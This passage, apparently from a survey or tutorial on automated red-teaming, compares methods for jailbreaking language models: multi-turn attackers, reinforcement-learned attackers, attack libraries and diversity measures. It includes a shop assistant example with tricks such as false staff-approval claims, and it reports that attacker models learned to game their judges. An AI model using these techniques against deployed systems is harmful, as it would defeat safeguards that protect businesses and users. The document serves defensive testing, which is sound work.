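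*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes a less scripted approach developed at Meta. The Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT) gives a general-purpose model written descriptions of seven known techniques, such as fictional scenarios, and lets it choose and combine them. Before each message, the attacker model writes notes on the last reply, the conversation's progress and the technique to try next. Testers can add a technique by describing it in plain language, without retraining the model. Attack libraries build on this idea by storing techniques that worked.

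GOAT allowed five turns per conversation and ten conversations per goal. It drew at least one unsafe reply from Llama 3.1 on 97% of 100 goals and from GPT-4-Turbo on 88%. Pavlova and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo with the same attacker model and reported that GOAT did better within five turns. Crescendo escalates gradually and usually has ten turns, so this limit put it at a disadvantage.

### What later comparisons found

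The target models in these papers are now several generations old, and the scores were never directly comparable. For example, Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 on 48% of goals, while Mehrotra and colleagues reported 60%. Russinovich and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 76% of goals within ten runs, and in 40% of individual runs. The three teams used different attacker models and judges, and they did not all use the same requests or version of GPT-4.

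Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attackers on 159 harmful requests under equal conditions. They first ran each attacker with its original settings and its own judge. They then limited all five to ten exchanges with the target, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. With GPT-4o as the target, the share of requests that succeeded was:

| Attacker | Original settings, own judge | Equal limits, three judges |
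|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% |

Crescendo, the oldest of the better-known methods here, rose from fourth place to first. But on GPT-5, its success rate under equal limits was 18.3%, behind X-Teaming's 25.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped components between attackers. The component that writes the next message made the most difference, while those that revise failed messages and decide when to retry or restart had moderate effects. The two strongest attackers both write each message after reading the conversation so far, which may explain why they did better than attackers that mostly plan their messages in advance. An attacker that combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's revision and control outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets.

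This study leaves out PAIR, TAP and GOAT, so it can't rank all the methods. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based method on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A tester who reruns PAIR today with its original attacker would therefore learn little from a low score.

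### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

The attackers described so far start again with every goal. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's parameters, so that it writes better attacks from the outset. The attacker writes an attack *a*, the target gives a response L(*a*), and a judge scores that response against the goal P. Training then makes high-scoring attacks more likely. A typical objective is to maximise

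average of J(L(*a*); P) − β × drift

Here J is the judge's score, and β sets the strength of the same kind of drift penalty that Perez and colleagues used.

The tester wants to reward the true success criterion, s, but training can only use J. A response that the judge wrongly accepts therefore earns as much reward as a real violation, and is often easier to obtain.

Padmakumar and colleagues saw this when they trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a simple detector supplying the reward. Besides the vague requests for security scripts, they found that an attacker could learn to copy the example attack from its instructions, which reliably earned the reward if the example already worked.

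Narrowly trained attackers also transfer poorly. An attacker rewarded only for offensive replies gets no feedback on how to cause data theft or an unauthorised refund. In many designs the attacker's input does not state a goal, so a tester cannot ask for a different one. Training against a single target adds to the problem, because the attacker may learn weaknesses specific to that model. Some later methods add a reward for variety, and others use self-play so that the target changes during training.

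### An attacker that takes new goals in plain language

Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA designed a general-purpose attacker that could be trained without a specialised detector for each goal.

The 15 training goals came from garak and mostly concerned offensive content, such as insults, threats and slurs. The goals held back for testing were mostly technical, such as producing malware, exploiting a flaw in a web template system, and writing code that imports software packages that do not exist. This is a demanding test of transfer because skill at eliciting insults may not help with these goals.

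Training worked as follows:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the examples and disguises for the attacker's instructions, along with five yes-or-no questions per goal for checking whether a response achieved it.
2. The attacker, a much smaller model called Qwen3-8B, wrote five attacks for each instruction.
3. The target replied to each attack, and a judge model used the five questions to decide whether it had succeeded.
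4. The attacker received −0.2 for output with no readable attack, 0 for a failed attack and 1 for a success. The training algorithm then reinforced attacks that scored above the average for their group of five.

The researchers used 36,220 instructions for training, 100 for validation, 1,000 for testing on the training goals and 29,400 for testing on unseen goals. They trained against three targets, with either Qwen3-8B or the target itself as the judge. Using the target as the judge generally worked better.

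The baseline was the same Qwen3-8B before training, with the same detailed instructions. Average success rates over attempts for the version that did best in validation were:

| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.89% | 85% |
| Unseen | 20.87% | 29.35% |

The attacker improved by 51 percentage points on familiar goals and by about 8 on unseen ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and garak's detectors judged the unseen ones. The detectors mostly search for fixed patterns and missed some malware because they did not recognise the programming language. The goals that changed during preparation also lowered the average. Even so, most of what the attacker learned seems to have been specific to its training goals. Success on some unseen goals peaked before the end of training, while success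 on familiar goals was highest after three passes through the data.

Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on unseen goals. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, because this other version had not been selected in validation and a tester with a new goal would not know to choose it.

The broader training reduced cheating. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant examples of the attacker exploiting the judge, which they attribute to the varied instructions and questions. The attacks were also more detailed than those from single-goal training.

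The baseline isolates the effect of training well, but the study did not compare the trained attacker with PAIR, TAP or GOAT, which need no training, so it leaves open whether training is the best use of the compute. Training used roughly 540,000 attacks, over three passes with five attacks per instruction, and took about 45 hours on two machines with eight H100 processors each. Each result comes from a single run. The study also tested models without business tools or records, so the attacker's success against a refund rule is unknown.

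### Choosing a method

The number of queries only roughly indicates how much compute an attack uses. In *Risk Under Pressure*, a PAIR step takes one pass through the attacker in addition to the target's work, while a GCG step tests 128 candidate suffixes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* discounts successes by the number of steps used, and PAIR's score drops more than GCG's on that measure. Because a step involves such different work in each method, this result is weak evidence of which would take less compute to run.

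The figures below come from the original settings, and a tester can change most of them.

| Method | Access to the target | Queries per goal | Readability | Fit to a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Black-box | One per template | Readable but easy to recognise | Poor: only the inserted goal changes |
| GCG | Parameters | About 256,000 | Mostly gibberish | Poor: ignores business rules and plausible users |
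| PAIR | Black-box | Up to 90 | Readable | Good if the instructions include the operator's rules and examples |
| TAP | Black-box | Averages of 12 to 116 | Readable | As for PAIR, but the off-topic check needs adapting too |
| Crescendo | Black-box, with conversation history and a way to delete messages or restart | Up to 100 | Readable, and each message may look harmless | Good for chat assistants |
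| GOAT | Black-box, with conversation history | Up to 50 | Readable | Good: testers can describe new goals and techniques |
| General-purpose trained attacker | Black-box | One per attack, after roughly 540,000 in training | Readable | Accepts new goals, but with modest gains so far |

A conversational attacker like GOAT is a sensible start for testing the refund rule, with the shop's policy and a few realistic customer stories in its instructions. The tester should turn off message deletion and allow as many messages as the threat model does. PAIR is a cheaper choice for places where a customer can send only one message, such as the reason box on the returns form. Training an attacker makes more sense for a company that tests many models against many goals, because it can spread the training cost across those tests.

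## Attack libraries that grow between tests

PAIR and TAP start every attack goal with an empty history. If PAIR needs ten queries to find that a certain kind of story works on a target, it may need about ten more to find the same thing for the next goal. An attack library avoids this repetition by storing a growing set of attack methods, with records of how each has performed, for later tests to reuse.

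### What a library stores

The simplest entry is a prompt that worked, but its wording usually fits only one request. Most systems therefore store a description of the method, along with the evidence for it. For the online shop, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Method | Ask for a correction to the order record before asking for the refund |
| Past cases | Worked for a late refund, failed for a discount above 10% |
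| Success rate | 6 of 40 attempts |
| Cost | 9 messages per success, on average |
| Combinations | Works more often after a complaint about damaged goods |
| Last tested | The March version of the assistant |

*ASPIRE* stores more general lessons about how to search, such as trying a different source of retrieved content after repeated refusals, or dropping an approach that no longer produces anything new. It records information about the current target separately, to avoid assuming that other agents share its peculiarities.

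### AutoDAN-Turbo: strategies from score gains

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built a library from nothing. They define a strategy as any added text information that raises the score a judge gives to the target's reply. The system works as follows:

1. An attacker model tries to jailbreak the target on 50 harmful requests, with no strategies to draw on. It makes up to 150 attempts per request, and a scorer model rates each reply.
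2. The software picks two attempts from the log at random. If one scored higher, a summariser model compares the two prompts and writes down what seems to have made the difference, as a named strategy with a definition and an example. The summariser also sees the existing strategies, so that it can avoid duplicates.
3. The library stores the strategy with both prompts and the gain in score. The index key is an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) of the target's reply to the weaker prompt.
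4. During a later attack, the software finds the stored replies most similar to the target's latest one. From those entries it selects the strategies with the largest gains and gives them to the attacker.

The search in step 4 looks for strategies that worked after a similar refusal, even if the request was different. If the shop's assistant answers that a refund needs staff approval, the software could retrieve a strategy that once got past the same answer about a discount. When the retrieved strategies produced only small gains, the attacker is instructed to avoid them and invent a different one.

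After this warm-up, the system went through the 400 requests in HarmBench five times, adding strategies to its library. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and measured success on the same 400 requests. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, the system succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for the next-best method. Not counting the queries that built the library, a version with a smaller attacker needed 6.7 queries per success, compared with about 52 for PAIR and TAP.

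Step 2 is the weak point because the summariser can attribute a gain to a strategy that didn't cause it. Two prompts can differ in many ways, and the scorer was a small model whose ratings may be wrong.

### AutoRedTeamer: attacks from published research

*AutoRedTeamer* takes many of its methods from other people's papers. One of its two agents maintains the library:

1. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for jailbreak research from the past year. It scores each paper on novelty, difference from the existing library and reported performance.
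2. It proposes new attacks, either by adapting a published method or by combining ideas from several papers.
3. It writes each attack as a piece of Python code.
4. It tries the code on a subset of HarmBench. If the attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it. Attacks that pass go into the library with their first success rate.

The library began with four attacks designed by people, including PAIR and a template by Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. The agent added eight more. It took some from papers, such as rewriting a request in the past tense, and devised others itself, such as one based on obscure cultural references. On its own, the cultural attack succeeded 48% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 63% for Pliny's template.

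The second agent runs the tests and chooses the next attack. Its memory holds past test cases with the attacks chosen for them, running totals of each attack's success and cost, and the sequence of attacks tried so far on the current case. For a new case, it looks up similar past ones and checks which attacks and combinations worked.

On GPT-4o, the system succeeded on 69% of goals with this memory and 43% without it. A large library can do worse than one of its own attacks if the selection is poor. When the system picked attacks at random, it succeeded on 12% of goals, while PAIR alone succeeded on 53%.

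### What AutoRedTeamer achieved

The table shows the share of 240 HarmBench goals on which each method succeeded. These results date from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four targets.

| Target | AutoRedTeamer | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% | 66% | 53% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% | 88% | 81% |
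| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 2% | 5% | 4% |

AutoRedTeamer's advantage was greatest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Pliny's template alone reached 14% there. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better.

The two systems also had very different set-up costs. AutoRedTeamer used 82 model calls to extend its library, while AutoDAN-Turbo used about 60,000 to build one. This comparison favours AutoRedTeamer, which started with four working attacks and could read about others that researchers had already spent their own queries finding. AutoDAN-Turbo was also cheaper to run once its library existed, at 8 calls per goal on Llama-3.1-70B compared with 14. The number of goals needed to recover the extra set-up cost is

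(60,000 − 82) ÷ (14 − 8) ≈ 10,000

On GPT-4o, where the figures were 6 and 16 calls, the break-even point is about 6,000 goals. A team with a few dozen goals would never make up for the calls spent building the library, but a laboratory that tests many models might.

*AutoRedTeamer* also reports how much the agent's additions contributed on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Library | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human and agent-proposed attacks | 82% |
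| Agent-proposed attacks only | 78% |
| Human attacks only | 75% |

The additions raised the success rate by seven percentage points, or about 17 of the 240 goals, which is a useful but modest gain. The best combination in the system's memory joined two of the original human attacks and succeeded 83% of the time on its own, about as often as the full system. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best result from many combinations on the same benchmark. Still, much of the library's value on this target may have come from finding one good pair.

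In a second experiment, AutoRedTeamer wrote its own test prompts from the names of 314 risk categories. Against Llama-3-8B, these prompts had a success rate of 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench, a set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. The generated prompts appeared about as varied. But AutoRedTeamer could revise its prompts after each failure, while the AIR-Bench prompts were fixed, so the gap reflects the extra attempts as well as the quality of the prompts.

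### Evidence for lifelong improvement

The AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer papers both use the word "lifelong", which implies that a library keeps getting better at new goals and new targets. Their main results can't show this, because AutoDAN-Turbo was scored on the same 400 requests it had learned from, and AutoRedTeamer chose which attacks to add to its library using part of the benchmark that supplied its final score.

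A pass mark such as 30% also admits some weak attacks by luck. An attack that works 20% of the time has about a 20% chance of passing a test on 20 prompts, where it needs at least six successes. If the agent retests it after each of four revisions that don't change its success rate, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 66%. A second test on fresh prompts would reject most of these weak attacks.

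Liu and colleagues tested their library on harmful requests from other datasets, and success fell by less than 4%. Overlap between the requests used for learning and scoring therefore explains little of their result. However, the system eventually stopped finding new strategies on its own, though it could still build on techniques from other people. In one experiment, after the system had gone 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy, they gave it seven techniques from published papers. The library grew from 56 strategies to 70, and success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%.

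*Claudini* (2026) describes a more recent system with a similar limit. A coding agent develops attack algorithms for models whose parameters it can read, and each new algorithm joins a pool that the agent can build on. New ideas were rare, but the best algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out queries against one safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. Recombining known methods can evidently produce much stronger attacks.

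### Removing weak entries

In *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a library only grows, lucky successes become hard to tell from reliable methods, and outdated methods crowd out better ones. Their system, MemoAttack, puts each new method on probation, activates it if there is enough evidence that it works, and retires it if its results decline. The system still tries retired methods occasionally, and either reactivates or eventually removes them.

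To choose between methods, MemoAttack has to weigh a long record against a promising short one. It keeps two estimates for each method, one for making progress and one for completing the jailbreak, and draws a random value from each:

score = w₁ × (progress draw) + w₂ × (success draw)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are fixed, and the system then adjusts the score for how well the method suits the current situation. The draws of a method's success rate vary widely when there is little evidence and very little when there is a lot. For example, a method with two successes in two tries and one with 60 in 80 might both have an estimated success rate of about 75%. Draws for the method with 80 tries will stay close to 75%, while draws for the method with two could easily be 50% or 95%. The newer method therefore gets regular trials without displacing the proven one.

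Zhang and colleagues filled the memory using 100 AdvBench requests and measured success on 150 others. They then removed one component at a time, with Qwen3.5 as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No new or modified methods | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No probation or retirement | 82.0% | 21.2 |
| Random choice of methods | 78.7% | 26.0 |
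| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

Random choice again lost much of the library's benefit. In a longer run of 400 requests, the average number of attempts per request fell from 19.7 in the first 50 to 10.9 in the last 50. Filling the memory had taken 1,145 attempts, which was over half of all attempts after 50 requests but only 17% after 400.

This is better evidence of improvement than the earlier papers offer, because the researchers kept the set-up and test requests separate. But Golchin and Wetter found many near-duplicates in AdvBench, so some of the saving may come from requests that nearly repeat earlier ones.

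### How libraries age

Even a well-managed library can become less useful when the target model changes. Developers may train a new model to resist a known attack or add a filter to block the attack, and a model can also respond differently for unrelated reasons.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, which took an average of 28 minutes per attack. The success rates were on average within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, although individual attacks differed by up to 20 points. The researchers then ran all 30 attacks against ten models with the same requests and judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. One attack, TAP, succeeded 86% of the time in their reproduction on GPT-4o but 0% of the time on GPT-5.1.

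Most of these attacks first appeared in papers that reported high success on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so some decline on other models was likely. Results for individual models also differed widely from the averages. One attack succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on GPT-OSS-120B, while another reached 82% on GPT-OSS-120B. A tester who pruned the library using results from only one of these models would discard an attack that worked on the other.

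Attack success also varies by target among newer models. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 30 jailbreak papers into reusable written instructions and tested them on three models. The attacks succeeded 90.6% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 31.3% on GPT-5.5 and 11.4% on Claude Opus 4.8. A success rate stored in a library is therefore of little use unless the entry also names the target.

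Newer models are usually harder to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with later release dates, most clearly within a model family. But in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the newest of the three targets, Fable 5.1, was the least robust. A simple persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A library that had deleted this attack after testing Fable 5 would have missed the weakness in Fable 5.1, which is a good reason to keep retired methods and retest them occasionally.

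Recording why an attack stopped working also helps. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) repeated a test from May 2026 on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the researchers had disclosed their attack. The attack was much weaker but still partly effective. OpenAI's filters blocked two older methods, which fill the prompt with 256 harmful examples, before they reached the model. Those two results don't show whether the model itself can resist these methods, which might work again wherever it runs without the filters.

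Retesting a library of attacks takes more tokens than adding to it. Wu and colleagues used about 33,000 tokens to convert each of six papers for storage, but roughly 70,000 to adapt a stored method to a single request and target. At that rate, trying 30 methods on 20 goals against one target would take about 42 million tokens. A tester with a large library may therefore be able to retest only a sample of it after each update.

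### Moving a library to a new target

A tester who changes models would like to reuse the attack library. Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies by attacking Llama-2-7B, then used it unchanged on six other models. With Llama-2-7B also as the attacker, the success rate was 27.5% on the original target and between 31.8% and 48.0% on the others. The strategies could clearly be used on other models, but success also depended on the attacker. With the same library, replacing the attacker with Llama-3-70B raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B from 39.2% to 57.0%. All of these runs used the library, so they don't show how much it contributed.

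Another option is to transfer knowledge of which entries to choose. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started from an existing collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. One request and two tactics can be combined in over eight trillion ways, far too many to try. They trained a small neural network to predict which combinations would succeed, using the results of 10,000 attempts. The table gives success rates over attempts for the version that most strongly favoured combinations it expected to work:

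| Target | Random choice | Trained on the other model | Trained on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The network trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well on Mistral-7B as one trained there directly. When it was trained on Mistral-7B and tested on Llama-3-70B, its success rate fell by nearly half but was still much better than random choice. Both models are older and open, so the result may not hold for current commercial ones.

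*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer on more recent systems: computer-use agents, which read the screen and use the mouse, keyboard and terminal. The attacker placed an indirect prompt injection in a forum comment that the agent would read during an ordinary task. After each failed attack, a model diagnosed the failure and added a general principle for avoiding it to a library shared by all tasks. An oracle checked the state of the computer, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and finished the user's task.

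Xiong and colleagues took two principles learned on Claude Opus 4.6 and added them, one at a time, to the starting library for two other targets. The table shows the share of 50 tasks that succeeded within ten attempts, except that the fixed template used the same text every time:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 4% | 0% |
| Starting library | 10% | 8% |
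| With one transferred principle | 14% or 16% | 12% or 18% |
| With learning on the target itself | 24% | 28% |

The transferred principles helped, but learning on the new target helped more. The differences are small in absolute terms, since a rise from 10% to 16% is three tasks. The result in the last row is also somewhat inflated, because the system was scored on the same 50 tasks it learned from. In a separate test, the researchers froze the full library and used it on 50 tasks of a kind not seen during learning. Success rose from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. This is good evidence that a library can help with new tasks, although the harmful actions were still general ones, such as deleting files.

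### From general harms to a bank or clinic

These experiments barely test whether attacks transfer to a particular business, which is a harder problem. Zymet and colleagues work at Capital One, a bank, but tested general harms on three open models. The new datasets that Liu and colleagues used also contained general harmful requests. In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, a well-known jailbreak did worse than simply asking for the forbidden action, so a high success rate on general harms is weak evidence that an attack will break a business rule.

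The rule for admitting attacks can make the problem worse. For example, the trick of asking the shop's assistant to correct a delivery date is useless for obtaining malware, so it would score close to zero on HarmBench. A 30% pass mark on that benchmark would keep it out of the library. A bank or clinic using such a library could run thousands of attacks without trying the ones that matter most to it.

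The shop could still start from a general library, since methods such as gradual escalation may work on many kinds of rule. But it should track success rates for its own goals separately and use them to decide which new methods to add. It should also set some rules aside to check whether methods learned on refunds also work on discounts. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the original version of any method the system revises and testing the revision on independent cases, because changes that raise the success rate can turn the original into a different method.

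A shop has far fewer rules than HarmBench has requests, so it will measure each attack method's success rate on few cases and should be slow to discard a method. Attacks the shop has already blocked are also worth keeping as a quick check on later versions of the assistant.

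## Measuring and increasing the variety of attacks

A trained attacker or a large attack library can produce thousands of successful attacks, but many of them may exploit the same flaw. The success rate doesn't show this, so testers also need to measure how much the attacks differ. Some attackers are now built to produce varied attacks.

### A thousand successes and three flaws

Suppose an automated test of the shop's assistant records 1,000 successes, no two worded alike. Someone sorts them and finds the following:

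| Successes | Goal | Method | Underlying flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | Late refund | Claim that an employee approved it | The assistant takes the customer's word for staff approval |
| 260 | Discount above 10% | Claim that an employee approved it | Same |
| 130 | Late refund | Upload a fake approval email | Same |
| 150 | Late refund | Ask for a corrected delivery date first | The assistant can edit delivery dates |
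| 30 | Discount above 10% | Ask for several small discounts in turn | The limit applies to each discount, not to the total |

The test produced 1,000 differently worded attacks, but they used only four methods, pursued two goals and exposed three flaws. The number of flaws matters most to the developers, because each flaw needs its own fix. Another 10,000 prompts claiming staff approval would reveal no new flaws.

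Testers can count flaws by fixing one and rerunning the successful attacks. If the refund and discount tools start checking the approval log, 820 of the attacks should fail and 180 should still work. But the fix has to address the cause. A filter for the words "your manager promised" would also stop many of these attacks, but a reworded claim would get past it, so testers should also try new wordings.

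### What the common measures capture

Few researchers count flaws this way, since it takes human judgement and a system they can change. Most use automatic measures of the attack text.

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording by comparing each attack with the others and scoring how many short sequences of words they share. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − Self-BLEU as its main diversity score, so a higher score means less repetition. Many paraphrases of the same attack could still score well, because the measure compares only wording.

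Embedding distance measures how much a set of attacks varies in meaning, by averaging the distance between the embeddings of each pair. It scores some paraphrases as similar, but it combines differences in topic, method and style into one number. Two attacks that falsely claim approval, one for shoes and one for a lamp, could be further apart than two attacks that use different tricks for the same lamp. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attackers trained to increase this distance do not necessarily vary their attack style or the type of risk.

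An attacker can also appear less varied just because it writes longer messages. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured attacks from an untrained model and found an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26 between attacks in the shortest pairs, but only 0.20 to 0.21 in the longest.

Category counts require someone, or a classifier, to label each attack. *ASPIRE* summarises the labels with two formulas, where *p* is the share of successes in each of K categories:

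evenness = −Σ *p* ln *p* ÷ ln K

Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*²

Evenness runs from 0, when every success is in one category, to 1, when all categories have equal shares. The Simpson index is roughly the chance that two successes picked at random belong to different categories. For the shop's three flaws, with shares of 82%, 15% and 3%, evenness is about 0.50 and the Simpson index about 0.30. Neither score would show whether there was a fourth flaw that nobody had found.

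Measured variety also depends on which property the labels describe. *ASPIRE* ran its search with four attacker models. Evenness across attack methods was almost the same for all four, at 0.77 to 0.79, but evenness across consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. The model with the lowest evenness across consequences used as wide a mix of methods as the others, but its attacks mostly caused the same few kinds of harm.

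*ASPIRE* also counts each distinct combination of consequence, method and place where the attacker injected the text as a unique vulnerability. By that count, the shop would have five vulnerabilities, although three fixes would remove them all.

### Rainbow Teaming's archive

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built variety into the search itself. Their method keeps an archive, which is a grid with one prompt in each cell. One axis has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and the other has ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. The search runs as follows:

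1. A language model writes some starting prompts for the archive.
2. The software picks a stored prompt at random, then chooses a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
3. A mutator model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then its attack style.
4. The software discards the result if its wording is too close to the original prompt.
5. The target answers the new prompt. A judge model compares this answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer takes the cell.

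Moving between cells lets the search reuse successful prompts, since one that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 archived prompts drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. These older results come from small models, and the rate covers only the prompts kept as the best in their cells.

Removing the similarity check in step 4 raised the success rate to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.79, which means the prompts were more alike. The categories overlap, so minor changes to one strong prompt could fill many cells. The software also files each prompt under the mutator's target cell without using a classifier to check that it belongs there. A full grid can therefore overstate the variety of the prompts.

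Diversity scores for the same method can also differ widely between studies. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework that runs many attacks on the same targets, gave Rainbow Teaming a score below 0.001 because Rainbow Teaming's prompts were nearly identical across requests. The original Rainbow Teaming study measured variety across a whole archive of prompts, so the difference may come from how each study set up the method. Testers should measure the variety of their own runs rather than rely on a published score.

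### Rewarding an attacker for novelty

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. In 2024, Hong and colleagues proposed a curiosity reward that penalises an attacker for writing attacks similar to those in earlier batches.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, detail OpenAI's approach, in which one model proposes goals and another learns to achieve them. Each goal comes with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for judging success. Variety is easy to get at this stage because the example attacks don't have to work.

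During training, the attacker writes five attacks in a row for each goal and can see its earlier attempts. From the second attack on, part of its reward is

variety reward = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier attack in the series

In the full version, the researchers first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the comparison focuses on style. They multiply the variety reward by scores for success and length, so an original attack that fails receives little reward. The length score discourages the attacker from adding irrelevant text to make its attacks look different.

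They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attacks for each of 654 harmful goals. The table shows averages over three training runs, and higher variety scores are better:

| Attacker | Overall variety | Style variety | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
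| Separate goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, rewarded for overall variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, rewarded for style variety | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning almost always succeeded, but it produced almost the same attack each time. The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were far more varied. The curiosity reward's success rate varied widely between runs, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their higher variety score.

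However, these success rates come from a general moderation classifier. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the responses achieved the assigned goals, the rate was 15% for the version that wrote one attack at a time and 3% for the versions with a variety reward. The attacker models had largely written whatever the classifier would flag, regardless of their goals. The long list of goals therefore greatly overstates the range of harms that these attacks tested.

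This problem did not arise in a second experiment, on indirect prompt injection, which measured success only by the goal's own question. The full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, with a style variety of 0.62. Without the variety reward, it succeeded in 32%, with a style variety of 0.56, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whichever attack scores highest. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, instead learns to produce each attack *a* with a probability proportional to its reward R(*a*):

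P(*a*) = R(*a*) ÷ total reward of all possible attacks

If three attacks receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce mostly the first. An ideal GFlowNet would produce them in proportion to their rewards, which is 45%, 40% and 15% of the time.

The formula applies to individual texts, though, not to flaws. If 1,000 wordings of the false approval claim work, only ten wordings of the repeated discount request do, and every working version earns the same reward, the attacker will use the first trick 100 times as often.

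Lee and colleagues first adapted GFlowNets to red-teaming. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Turkish. They trained a small attacker, Qwen3-1.7B, in three stages: on example attacks, then as a GFlowNet against the target, and finally on its own successful attacks. After the first stage, 8% of its attacks succeeded and their average similarity was 0.62. After all three, 79% succeeded and the similarity fell to 0.54. Success and variety both improved, although the attacker started out weak and repetitive.

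Ozcam and colleagues found that their Turkish attacks succeeded more often than their English ones against Gemma 3 4B, the model used in training, but were less varied. Against the larger Gemma 3 12B, the English attacks kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones succeeded much less often than before. They attribute this drop to the lower variety of the Turkish attacks. That is plausible, but the larger model may also be safer in Turkish, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

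### Choosing varied ingredients

Another approach leaves the attacker model unchanged and varies its instructions. Adaptive Instruction Composition, the method used by Zymet and colleagues, considers 500 random combinations of stored requests and tactics in each round. As in MemoAttack, each gets a score drawn at random from a range around its predicted success, and the attacker uses the highest-scoring one. One setting widens these ranges to encourage exploration or narrows them to favour combinations similar to past successes. The software does not reuse a combination that has succeeded.

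The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts on Llama-3-70B:

| Selection | Successes | Distinct requests among them | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Wide ranges | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Narrow ranges | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

The system had almost three times as many successes with narrow ranges as with wide ones, but those successes covered 20% fewer distinct requests. A successful request appeared about four times on average, combined with different tactics. Wide ranges are better for a tester who wants to know which harmful requests the target will answer, even though the success rate is only about a third as high.

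### The trade-off between variety and success

Recent studies confirm that training an attacker to succeed does not by itself make its attacks more varied. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the untrained version of their general-purpose attacker produced slightly more varied successful attacks than the best trained versions.

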